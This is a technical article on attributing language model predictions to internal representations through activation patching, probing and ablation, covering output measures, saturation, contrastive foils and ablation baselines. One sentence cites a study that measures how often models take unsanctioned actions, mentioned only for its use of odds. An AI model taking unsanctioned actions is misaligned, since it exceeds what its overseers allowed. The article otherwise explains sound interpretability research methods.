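# Attributing language model predictions to internal representations by intervention

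## What it means to attribute a prediction to an internal representation

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece. It computes a long series of intermediate vectors along the way, and some of these carry information a person can name, such as the tense of a verb, the city a landmark stands in, or the contents of a square on a game board. Attributing a prediction to one of these internal representations means showing that the prediction depends on it, and how strongly. The most direct test is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the representation partway through the computation, lets the network finish, and compares the new prediction with the original. This method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs.

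### From tokens to probabilities

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the usual picture of these updates, in which each token position has a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output.

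A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other token positions, and its feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Write $a^l$ and $m^l$ for what these two parts of layer $l$ add at a given position. After $L$ layers the residual stream there holds

$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^l + m^l),$$

where $x^0$ is the vector the token started with. To get a prediction, the model multiplies $x^L$ by an unembedding matrix $U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result for token $w$ is its logit, $x^L \cdot U_w$. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

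$$P(w) = \frac{e^{\,x^L \cdot U_w}}{\sum_v e^{\,x^L \cdot U_v}}.$$

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives this account with an additional normalization step, omitted here. The model makes such a prediction at every position. To produce a longer text, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever layer 3 writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it, and every later layer takes the whole sum as its input. Attention also moves information between positions. A head in layer 11 takes in the layer-10 activations at its own position and all earlier ones, but not later ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions.

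Intervening on the activation after layer 10 at position 5 can affect only layers 11 and above, at position 5 and later positions. If the prediction at position 12 then changes, at least one attention head above layer 10 must have carried the difference away from position 5.

### Information that is there and information that the model uses

A representation is the part or pattern of an activation that carries a given piece of information. The usual tool for finding one is a probe, which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as a classifier or regressor that learns to predict a feature of interest from a network's internal activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech, which should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun from the activations for "The cat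 meows for dinner". The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that this probe can extract.

A probe can recover information from a representation even if the model does not use that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers $(i, j, k)$ and computes three hidden values, $h_1 = i + j$, $h_2 = i + j + k$ and $h_3 = k$. Its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$, the sum of the inputs, so $h_1$ has no effect on the output. Because a probe on $h_1$ recovers $i + j$ without error, someone relying on the probe alone might well conclude that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in $h_1$, and then adds the third.

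We can determine whether the network follows the two-step recipe by editing $h_1$. We feed in $(1, 2, 3)$, for which the output is 6, and overwrite $h_1$ with 9, its value for $(4, 5, 6)$. If the network followed the recipe, it would now output $9 + 3 = 12$. It still outputs 6, because the weight on $h_1$ is zero.

Trained networks, like the hand-built network with dead units, can contain information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the task, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the answers apart. Probes still recovered tense from these encoders with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well as on encoders trained on the same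 amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy dropped to between 60 and 63 percent when the encoders started from random ones. The evidence that the encoders did not need tense is indirect, because it rests on what training rewarded. Nobody in this experiment changed the tense information to check that the answers stayed the same.

More recent work on transformers does include that step. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could decode nesting depth and distance from the activations, even on strings unlike the training data, yet ablating the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behavior. Masking only the attention link to the innermost open bracket made performance collapse.

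A probe can also depend only partly on information the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Ablating the features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 percent of outputs. Ablating equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. So the probe had picked up information the model used, along with a good deal that the model mostly ignored, and the probe's accuracy alone could not have distinguished the two.

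### The procedure

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw the practical consequence: to link information to behavior, remove or change it selectively and see whether the later computation changes as expected. In outline this takes very little. Choose a number that summarizes the prediction, such as the probability of one token, and call it the output measure $f$. Choose a representation, which means a layer, a token position and the relevant part of the activation there. Run the model as usual and record the activation $x$ and the measure $f(x)$. Then run it again on the same input, replace $x$ with an edited version $x'$ when the computation reaches the chosen place, and let every later step recompute from there. The result is the sensitivity

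$$S = f(x) - f(x').$$

When we write $f$ as a function of $x$, we treat everything after the chosen place as one function and hold the rest of the run fixed. A positive $S$ means the edit lowered the measure, so the representation's original content was supporting the prediction, and a negative $S$ means it was working against it. Li and colleagues use this same subtraction on Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello, editing one board square at a time.

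The edited activation often comes from another input. In the demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the base run uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model predicts "Rome". The source run is about the Eiffel Tower. Copying the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the base run at the same layer changes the prediction to "Paris". If $f$ is the probability of "Rome", $S$ is positive.

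One can also read that activation without intervening on it. The logit lens does this by applying the unembedding matrix at an intermediate layer to see which tokens the activation is closest to. For the activation at "Tower", it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. This ranking is a fair hint about what the activation contains, but it would have been a poor predictor of how the model would use those contents.

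### The counterfactual question

The sensitivity shows what this model would have predicted on this input if this one activation had been $x'$ and everything upstream had stayed the same. What the model would have predicted on another input is a separate question. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) separates the two using the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 percent, a ratio of about 13.1. The change in the ratio is the total effect of changing the word, through every route in the network.

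Vig and colleagues measure the indirect effect through one neuron by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and setting only that neuron to the value it takes under "man". They measure the direct effect by putting "man" in the prompt and holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. Their method for the indirect effect is an intervention in the sense used here, except that they report a proportional change, whereas $S$ is a difference.

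Questions of this form are hard to answer about people. A patient who took drug A never also took drug B under the same circumstances, so a trial can only estimate the difference from groups. A network can run twice on the same input, with and without the edit, so we can observe $S$ directly for a given input, edit and measure. We only need inference to interpret the result.

It means nothing apart from the measure, for a start. The experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped an internal state while a model was reasoning in writing toward an answer. The swap had a large effect on which candidate answer the model mentioned next. The answer it eventually gave changed in 0.5 percent of cases, against 0.3 percent with no swap at all. Somebody who measured only the next mention would call this state decisive, and somebody who measured only the final answer might never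 have noticed it. (The experiment set no bound on the effect in advance, so the small figure does not prove that the final answer is independent of the state.)

A large $S$ also does not establish what the representation does. Hu and colleagues call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role, and a second toy network from Geiger and colleagues illustrates it. For the inputs $(3, 4, 5, 2)$, one hidden value is $3 + 4 = 7$, the other is $5 + 2 = 7$, and the output is their sum, 14. Setting either hidden value to zero lowers the output by 7, so the two sensitivities are equal even though the hidden values hold different information.

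A better edit distinguishes them by using replacement values from a source run on $(1, 1, 5, 2)$, where only the first two inputs differ. Patching the first hidden value now gives $2 + 7 = 9$, and patching the second leaves the output at 14. The sensitivities are 5 and 0. They reflect content as well as importance, because only the first hidden value depends on the inputs that changed.

### Input tokens, attention weights and gradients

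Older forms of attribution score the input, which for a language model means asking which prompt tokens mattered for the output. That is a reasonable question, but tokens can be the wrong unit for the answer. In a game transcript, every token is a move, and the state of one square may depend on many moves, so no single token stands for it. Li and colleagues therefore attribute predictions to the board rather than the transcript. Editing a token also simultaneously changes every representation that depends on it, so it cannot show which of them carried the effect to the output.

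Attention weights come from inside the model and are easy to plot. Each weight is the share of a head's input that comes from one earlier position. It doesn't show what information the head took from that position or whether any later layer used it. In GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that intervening on only 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Most of the others contributed little, and many reduced the effect. Inspecting attention patterns can still help, and Vig had earlier picked out one of the important heads by eye. But all 144 heads have attention weights, and interventions were needed to establish which heads mattered for this prediction.

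Gradients have a causal meaning. The derivative of $f$ with respect to an activation is the rate at which $f$ would change under a vanishingly small edit to that activation. Geiger and colleagues show that integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, amounts to an average of many such tiny effects. A plain gradient can miss the effect of a change of realistic size.

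Suppose only two tokens have non-negligible probability and the logit difference between them is 6.9, which gives the likelier token a probability of 0.999. The slope of that probability is about 0.001 per unit of logit difference, so extrapolating from the gradient predicts that an edit lowering the difference by 10 would reduce the probability by 0.01. It would actually fall to about 0.04.

Saliency maps, which use gradients to color each pixel of an image by its importance, have a poor reputation. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) cites work in which these maps looked similar for trained and randomized networks. Lincroft and colleagues cite evidence that users read causal meaning into highlighted regions that the model does not rely on.

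### Origins

Kim and colleagues had come close to this procedure in image classifiers. They fitted a linear classifier to separate the activations for, say, striped pictures from those for random pictures, took the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the direction for "striped", and computed the derivative of the zebra logit along it. They named the vector a concept activation vector and the method TCAV. TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept rather than a pixel, but it does not run the model with edited activations. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues edited the state of an LSTM, an older kind of language model. They paused it after the subject of a sentence, used probes (which they called diagnostic classifiers) to nudge its state toward the correct grammatical number, and let it continue. The edit raised the share of natural sentences in which the model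 preferred the right verb form from 78.1 to 85.4 percent. That is a gain of three sentences out of 41, so the rise from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on 369 nonsense variants is the firmer result. Two papers in 2020 copied activations from one run into another. Vig and colleagues adapted causal mediation analysis, which statisticians had developed for cases such as a drug that causes headaches, leading patients to take aspirin, which also affects their health. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* introduced the interchange intervention, which replaces the vector at one location with the vector from the same location on another input and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesized algorithm predicts. The paper reports about seven million such swaps at one location in Google's BERT model. The largest set of examples its search found on which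 BERT behaved as the algorithm predicted had 98 members. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) still defines the operation in much the same way. In 2022, Li and colleagues combined these approaches in the latent saliency map, which shows how sensitive one predicted move is to each board square. They describe it as a generalization of TCAV, with an actual edit in place of the derivative.

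## Choosing the prediction and measuring sensitivity

The sensitivity $S = f(x) - f(x')$ depends on the output measure $f$ as much as on the edit. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", $f$ could be the probability of "Rome", its logit, the gap between "Rome" and "Paris", or whether "Rome" is still the top answer. The same edit can look decisive by one measure and negligible by another, mostly because of how the measures are calculated. Experimenters must also choose which alternative to compare the prediction against. Why the model predicted "Rome" rather than "Paris" is a different question from why it predicted "Rome" rather than "Italy", and experimenters can answer only one of them at a time.

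### Measures for a single next token

In the base run, token $w$ has logit $z_w$ and probability $P(w)$, and a prime marks the same quantity after the edit. The simplest measure is the drop in probability, $P(w) - P'(w)$. It suits questions about behavior, since a drop of 0.2 means that sampling from the model would produce this token about 20 fewer times in 100.

The change in logit, $z_w - z'_w$, is closer to what the layers do, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream adds a definite amount to each logit (normalization aside). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider logits the more natural unit for this reason. A single logit has an arbitrary baseline, though: an edit that raises every logit by 1 changes no prediction at all. The log probability removes the baseline by subtracting a term that all tokens share,

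$$\log P(w) = z_w - \log \sum_v e^{z_v},$$

and it suits a question about one answer with no particular competitor. Where there is a competitor $r$, the usual choice is the logit difference

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_w - z_r = \log \frac{P(w)}{P(r)}.$$

Subtracting the logits of $w$ and $r$ gives the same result as subtracting their log probabilities, because the shared normalizing term cancels. This difference is the log odds of $w$ against $r$, which does not depend on the logits of other tokens.

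The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does take in the whole vocabulary:

$$D(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}.$$

KL divergence is zero only if the edit left every probability unchanged. It is useful when a prediction has no obvious rival. It is also useful for checking whether part of a model reproduces the full model's output, which is why *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports it alongside accuracy. A large value shows that the prediction moved, but not whether it moved toward the source run's prediction or toward nonsense. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) addresses this by measuring the divergence from each of the two unedited runs and subtracting one from the other.

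The remaining measures count. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the edited output $\hat{y}'_i$ is the expected one, $y^*_i$:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}'_i = y^*_i].$$

Checking whether an edit produces the expected answer suits a hypothesis that predicts a specific new answer for each edit. Papers differ on what counts as the output. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) requires the expected token to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, while Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, require it to rank above only the base run's answer. The second test is easier to pass, so their scores are not comparable.

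Some predictions have several right answers, such as the legal moves in a game. If the set $L$ of right answers has $N$ members, one can take the set $T$ of the model's $N$ most likely tokens and count the errors, $E = |T \setminus L| + |L \setminus T|$, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues do for Othello. Because $T$ and $L$ are the same size, each wrong token in $T$ takes the place of a right one and so adds two to $E$.

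### Saturation

With just two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is $1/(1 + e^{-\mathrm{LD}})$. Take an edit that lowers the logit difference by 2 and apply it from three starting points:

| Logit difference | Probability | Drop in probability | Drop in log probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 6 | 0.9997 → 0.9975 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0015 |
| 0 → −2 | 0.50 → 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
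| −8 → −10 | 0.0003 → 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 2.00 | 0.0004 |

The edit divides the odds by about 7.4 in every row, but its effect on probability is nearly 200 times larger in the middle row than in the first, and over 1,000 times larger than in the last. Log probability understates the effect only when the probability is near 1. KL, which people often choose as the more complete measure, understates it near both 0 and 1 because it weights each token by its probability.

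When a model is nearly certain of an output, an edit has to remove most of the logit margin before the probability changes much. Suppose two representations each contribute 4 to a logit difference of 8. Removing either one lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.982, a drop of 0.018. Removing the other as well lowers it to 0.5, a further drop of 0.48. The two contribute equally to the logit difference, but the one removed second accounts for nearly all of the drop in probability. Someone who removed each one alone would probably conclude that neither matters.

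Very unlikely outputs pose a different problem because a probability cannot fall below zero. If a token has a probability of 0.0003, an intervention can lower it by at most 0.0003, however strongly the representation supported the token. Low probabilities are common in practice. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), which asks models for moral judgments, found that "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 in 59 percent of its examples, and it measures in logit space for that reason.

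Probability is still suitable if the question is what a user will see, and a fall from 0.9997 to 0.9975 is small in those terms. But the same change raises the chance of the other answer from 0.03 to 0.25 percent, roughly eightfold. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which measures how often models take unsanctioned actions, prefers odds because changes from 1 to 2 percent, from 33 to 50 percent and from 96 to 98 percent all roughly double them. Odds also seem right for attributing a prediction to a representation, because the representation's measured contribution shouldn't depend on how confident the model already was.

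### Token positions in GPT-2 XL

The choice of measure has changed a substantive finding at least once. Meng and colleagues argued in 2022 that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, recalls facts in its middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. To test this, they corrupted the subject with random noise, restored activations from an intact run, and measured the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied both the measure and the corruption.

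They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The source run used the intact prompt. For the base run, they either swapped in the other prompt's subject or added Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. They then copied feed-forward activations from the source run into the base run, five neighboring layers at a time, at each token position. Finally, they summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

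With swapped subjects, that ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. So the last subject token appears to matter much more than the middle tokens when swapped subjects are combined with probability, but less than them when noise is combined with logit difference. The type of corruption also affected which layers stood out. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with swapped subjects, and across window sizes the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

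Saturation would produce this kind of gap between the measures. The right answer is unlikely in the base run, so a small shift in the logit difference barely changes its probability, while a large shift changes it a lot. With two candidates and a starting logit difference of −6, a shift of 3 raises the probability by 0.045 and a shift of 6 raises it by 0.50, so a contribution twice as large gets eleven times the score. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and Nanda did not test it.

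Zhang and Nanda did trace a second discrepancy to the fact that probability can't fall below zero. Their test was indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small reads something like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that make the right name less likely. To test for them, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" in the base run, which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03. No patch could then score below −0.03, and their threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads. Using logit difference, they found both heads in both versions.

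These models are old and small, so the ratios may not carry over to newer ones. The argument about the floor still applies to newer models because it concerns probabilities rather than anything specific to GPT-2.

### Sharp and discrete measures

Heimersheim and Nanda turned this experience into practical advice the following year. They warn against overly sharp measures, chiefly probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. For exploratory work, they also warn against discrete measures, such as accuracy or the rank of the right answer. Usually many components contribute to a prediction, but a discrete measure shows no effect for those that fall short of the threshold and attributes the whole change to whichever one crosses it. In their example from GPT-2 medium, patching successive layers raises the logit difference gradually, but the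 answer's rank jumps at around layer 15 and its probability at around layer 17, so the layer that appears important depends on which of those two measures is used.

They consider discrete measures reasonable for confirming a finished hypothesis, because the question may then be whether the model gets the answer right. They generally recommend computing several measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where the measures disagree.

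Later work confirms that accuracy can miss a patch's effect both below and above the threshold. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, where models have to name the largest of several numbers, some patches have an interchange accuracy near zero but still change the logit difference. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that once a patch makes the model prefer the expected answer, accuracy cannot measure how much further another patch would push the model toward it.

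In three papers, KL gave results similar to those from other measures. The directional version in *What Drives Representation Steering?* performed about as well as logit difference. *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly the same heads and neurons with KL as with a score based on the model's internal vectors. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reached the same conclusions with KL as with differences in logits or probabilities, in the cases where it could compute KL. For some models, including Pythia-160M, rounding turned small probabilities into exact zeros, which made the divergence infinite.

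KL scores can also be wrong because of numerical error. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, scored connections between components by ablating each one and computing the KL divergence from the original output. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative, which is mathematically impossible, or off by more than 10 percent. At the standard 32-bit precision, 19, 46 and 59 percent of the scores were wrong in three experiments on GPT-2 models. The errors were in scores below about one millionth, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were correct in all three experiments. At 16-bit precision, though, only 38 percent of the top 1,000 were correct in the larger model. Computing the divergence directly from the logits with a better formula removed almost all the errors. Without that formula, a tiny KL score is not evidence that a representation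 has a small effect rather than none.

### Scaling by the difference between two runs

A drop of 2 in logit difference is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. When the edit comes from a source run, there is a natural comparison. Let $f_b$, $f_s$ and $f_e$ be the measure in the base run, the source run and the edited run. The recovery is

$$R = \frac{f_e - f_b}{f_s - f_b}.$$

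The score is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it had the same effect as replacing the whole input. Its numerator is $-S$, so the score is the sensitivity in other units. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses a similar scale that doesn't require a correct answer. It compares the model's own answers to an arithmetic problem and to a copy with the sign flipped. For answers of several tokens, it adds up the tokens' log probabilities.

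The score divides a patch's effect by the shift that changing the prompt causes. Errors in the measured effect therefore matter more when that shift is small, and the score is undefined when the shift is zero. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the model Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of two symbols and measured the logit difference between two answer words. Changing the counts shifted this difference by 3.18 when the symbols were in random order, but by only 0.24 when all of one kind came first. An error of 0.1 in a patch's effect is 3 percent of the first shift and 42 percent of the second.

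Dividing by a small probability can exaggerate an intervention's measured effect. Zhang and Nanda examined a score that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan devised for arithmetic. Part of the score divides the gain in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the base run. With swapped numbers, the base probability is usually tiny, and the division produced an extremely pronounced peak at certain layers, with much of its height coming from the small denominator.

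Recovery can also exceed 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a method to find a direction in the last activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B before the output. Patching along that direction moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole input did. They attribute most scores above 1 to the training objective, which rewards large effects, so a score of 3 here is not better evidence than a score of 1.

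Intermediate recovery values also need careful interpretation. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is −8 in the base run and 8 in the source run. A patch that only damages the computation, making both cities equally improbable, moves this difference to 0 and gets a recovery of 0.5, even though it has transferred nothing about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this false positive in general terms and suggest checking the two answers' log probabilities separately. If the log probability of "Rome" has fallen and that of "Paris" hasn't risen, the patch has probably only damaged the computation.

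### The rival token and the source input

People rarely want every cause of an event. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain things, describes explanation as contrastive, meaning that we ask why P happened rather than some alternative Q, called the foil. Asking "why P rather than not-P" is equivalent to asking for all the causes of P. The answer changes with the foil. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) gives the example of yellow leaves. The season matters when we ask why the leaves change in November rather than January, while their pigments matter when we ask why they turn yellow rather than blue. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) brought this framing to language models, scoring input tokens by how much they favored a target token over a foil.

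The rival token in a logit difference is a foil in this sense. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit of every name. In the sentence about John and Mary, the head has no effect on the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", but it adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" minus that of "the". Zhang and Nanda favor the first comparison because a head that boosts all names does not help choose between them. Someone asking why the model produced a name at all would need the second.

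Measuring the probability of "Mary" alone still compares it with other tokens, namely the rest of the vocabulary, with the most likely tokens counting most. The choice of comparison can matter a good deal. On Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts, GPT-2 XL's logit for the right answer was on average 6.85 higher than its logit for the rival answer. If those were the only two candidates, a gap of that size would give the right answer a probability of 0.999, but its average probability was 49 percent. Other tokens presumably took much of the remainder. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) warns that when nobody states the foil, readers may assume a different foil from the one the explanation used.

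If there are several natural rivals, one can use them together. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logit of the model's original confidence level, out of ten, with the mean logit of the other nine. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the right answer with the mean of all four options, because some components support an answer by suppressing its competitors. A mean gives likely and unlikely rivals equal weight, so raising the logit of one of nine rivals by 9 raises the mean by only 1, even if that rival is now the top answer. For different forms of one answer, it is better to add the probabilities before comparing, as *Rule vs.Consequence* does with "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes".

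The choice of source input also matters, because a patch can only reveal representations that differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates the representation of the language, while patching from a prompt that names the Louvre locates the representation of the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates the part of the model that determines which fact about the landmark to retrieve. Patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two, but misses any that represent only that the sentence is about a political leader.

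The effect on results can be drastic. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in the John-and-Mary task, they detected at most one of the three heads known to copy the right name to the output, whichever measure they used. When they changed the first two names instead, they detected all three with nearly every combination of measure and corruption. But they detected none of the heads that stop the model from repeating "John", most of which they had detected by changing the second "John". Each version exposed a different part of the same mechanism. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task", and so uses two kinds, one that swaps the correct answer's letter and one that swaps its content.

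### Signs and averages

There is little reason to discard the sign of $S$ for a single edit, but keeping it can be misleading when effects are averaged. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that patching had a positive effect on 27 examples and a negative effect on 55. A mean over all of them would understate how much the patch changes individual predictions, because the positive and negative effects partly cancel. The paper also cautions that switching to a signed measure after getting a disappointing mean changes the question being tested.

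Taking absolute values avoids the cancellation but biases the average effect upward. If an irrelevant edit shifts the logit difference up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average signed effect is about zero, but the average absolute effect is about 0.4. Every representation therefore appears to matter somewhat, so an absolute score is best compared with the score of an unrelated edit of similar size. KL scores need the same comparison because they are also never negative.

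Averaging scaled scores can also let examples with almost no difference between the base and source runs dominate the result. Suppose the runs differ by 10 in one example and 0.1 in another, and a patch moves the output by 5 and 0.3 respectively. The recoveries are 0.5 and 3, with a mean of 1.75, although the patch covered only about half the total distance. Dividing the mean effect by the mean difference, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do, prevents this distortion and gives 0.52.

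Even with sensible denominators, a mean near 1 can come from recoveries of 1.6 and 0.4. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) object to scaled logit differences because they have no upper limit, so overshooting in one place offsets failure in another. They add a measure based on interchange accuracy, which cannot exceed 1. This conflicts somewhat with the 2024 advice to prefer continuous measures, but one can follow both by using logit difference to find partial effects and accuracy to check that together they produce the right answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. This can happen with either measure unless one also looks at the spread across inputs.

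Patching can also be done in both directions, from A's run into B's and from B's into A's. Li, Khargonekar and Shen report the two directions separately, because an average of 0.5 could mean either that the patch half works both ways or that it works perfectly one way and not at all the other. Their score also penalizes overshooting, so moving the output 1.6 times as far as intended scores 0.4, the same as moving it 0.4 times as far.

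## Editing the representation

For a given output measure, the sensitivity depends on the edited activation $x'$. Copying in an activation from another run changes everything the two runs represent differently at that layer and position. A more targeted edit changes one piece of information, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, but it requires a probe, labeled examples or a hypothesis about how the model computes its answer. In the formulas below, $x_b$ is the activation in the base run and $x_s$ is the corresponding activation in the source run.

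### Copying a whole activation

Whole-state patching, as in the Colosseum example, replaces the base activation with the complete source activation:

$$x' = x_s.$$

This method requires no training and no assumptions about how the model encodes information, but the two prompts must line up, so that the fifth token, for example, has the same role in both. Each combination of layer and position requires another run, so testing 32 layers at 20 positions takes 640 runs for a single pair of prompts.

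The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Suppose the model answers correctly on a clean prompt and differently on a corrupted one. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether the original activation was necessary for the correct answer. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted run, which is called denoising, tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore that answer. If the answer depends on two components together, corrupting either one changes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one doesn't change it.

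Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word vectors are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of everything before it. For the same reason, copying the last layer's activation at the last position always transfers the source run's whole prediction, so we learn nothing about how the model arrived at it.

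### Ablation

Ablation removes information from an activation without aiming for a particular new value. The usual versions set the activation to zero, to its average over a set of reference inputs, or to its value on a randomly drawn input $z$:

$$x' = 0, \qquad x' = \mathbb{E}_z[x(z)], \qquad x' = x(z).$$

None of them needs a probe or a matched prompt. Zero is an arbitrary choice, though, because it doesn't generally mean "no information" to the later layers. If a neuron's output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, the information is in that small variation, but zeroing the neuron also removes a constant 5 that later layers may depend on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, and that the smaller models extracted with it had to keep more components to perform well.

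Replacing an activation with its average preserves the part that is constant across inputs, but the model may never produce that average value. For example, a neuron that always outputs −1 or 1 can average 0. Resampling uses a real activation from another input, but that activation contains information about the other input and may conflict with the rest of the base run.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of the original information deletion and the effect of misleading new information spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

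$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(M(z; a),\, M(z))\big].$$

$M(z)$ is the model's ordinary output on input $z$, $M(z; a)$ is its output with the activation held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The constant $a^*$ is the one with the lowest expected loss, found by gradient descent starting from the average activation. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of constants.

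Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 33 percent as much as mean ablation and 18 percent as much as resampling. By their definition, most of what the usual methods measured for a typical component was spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

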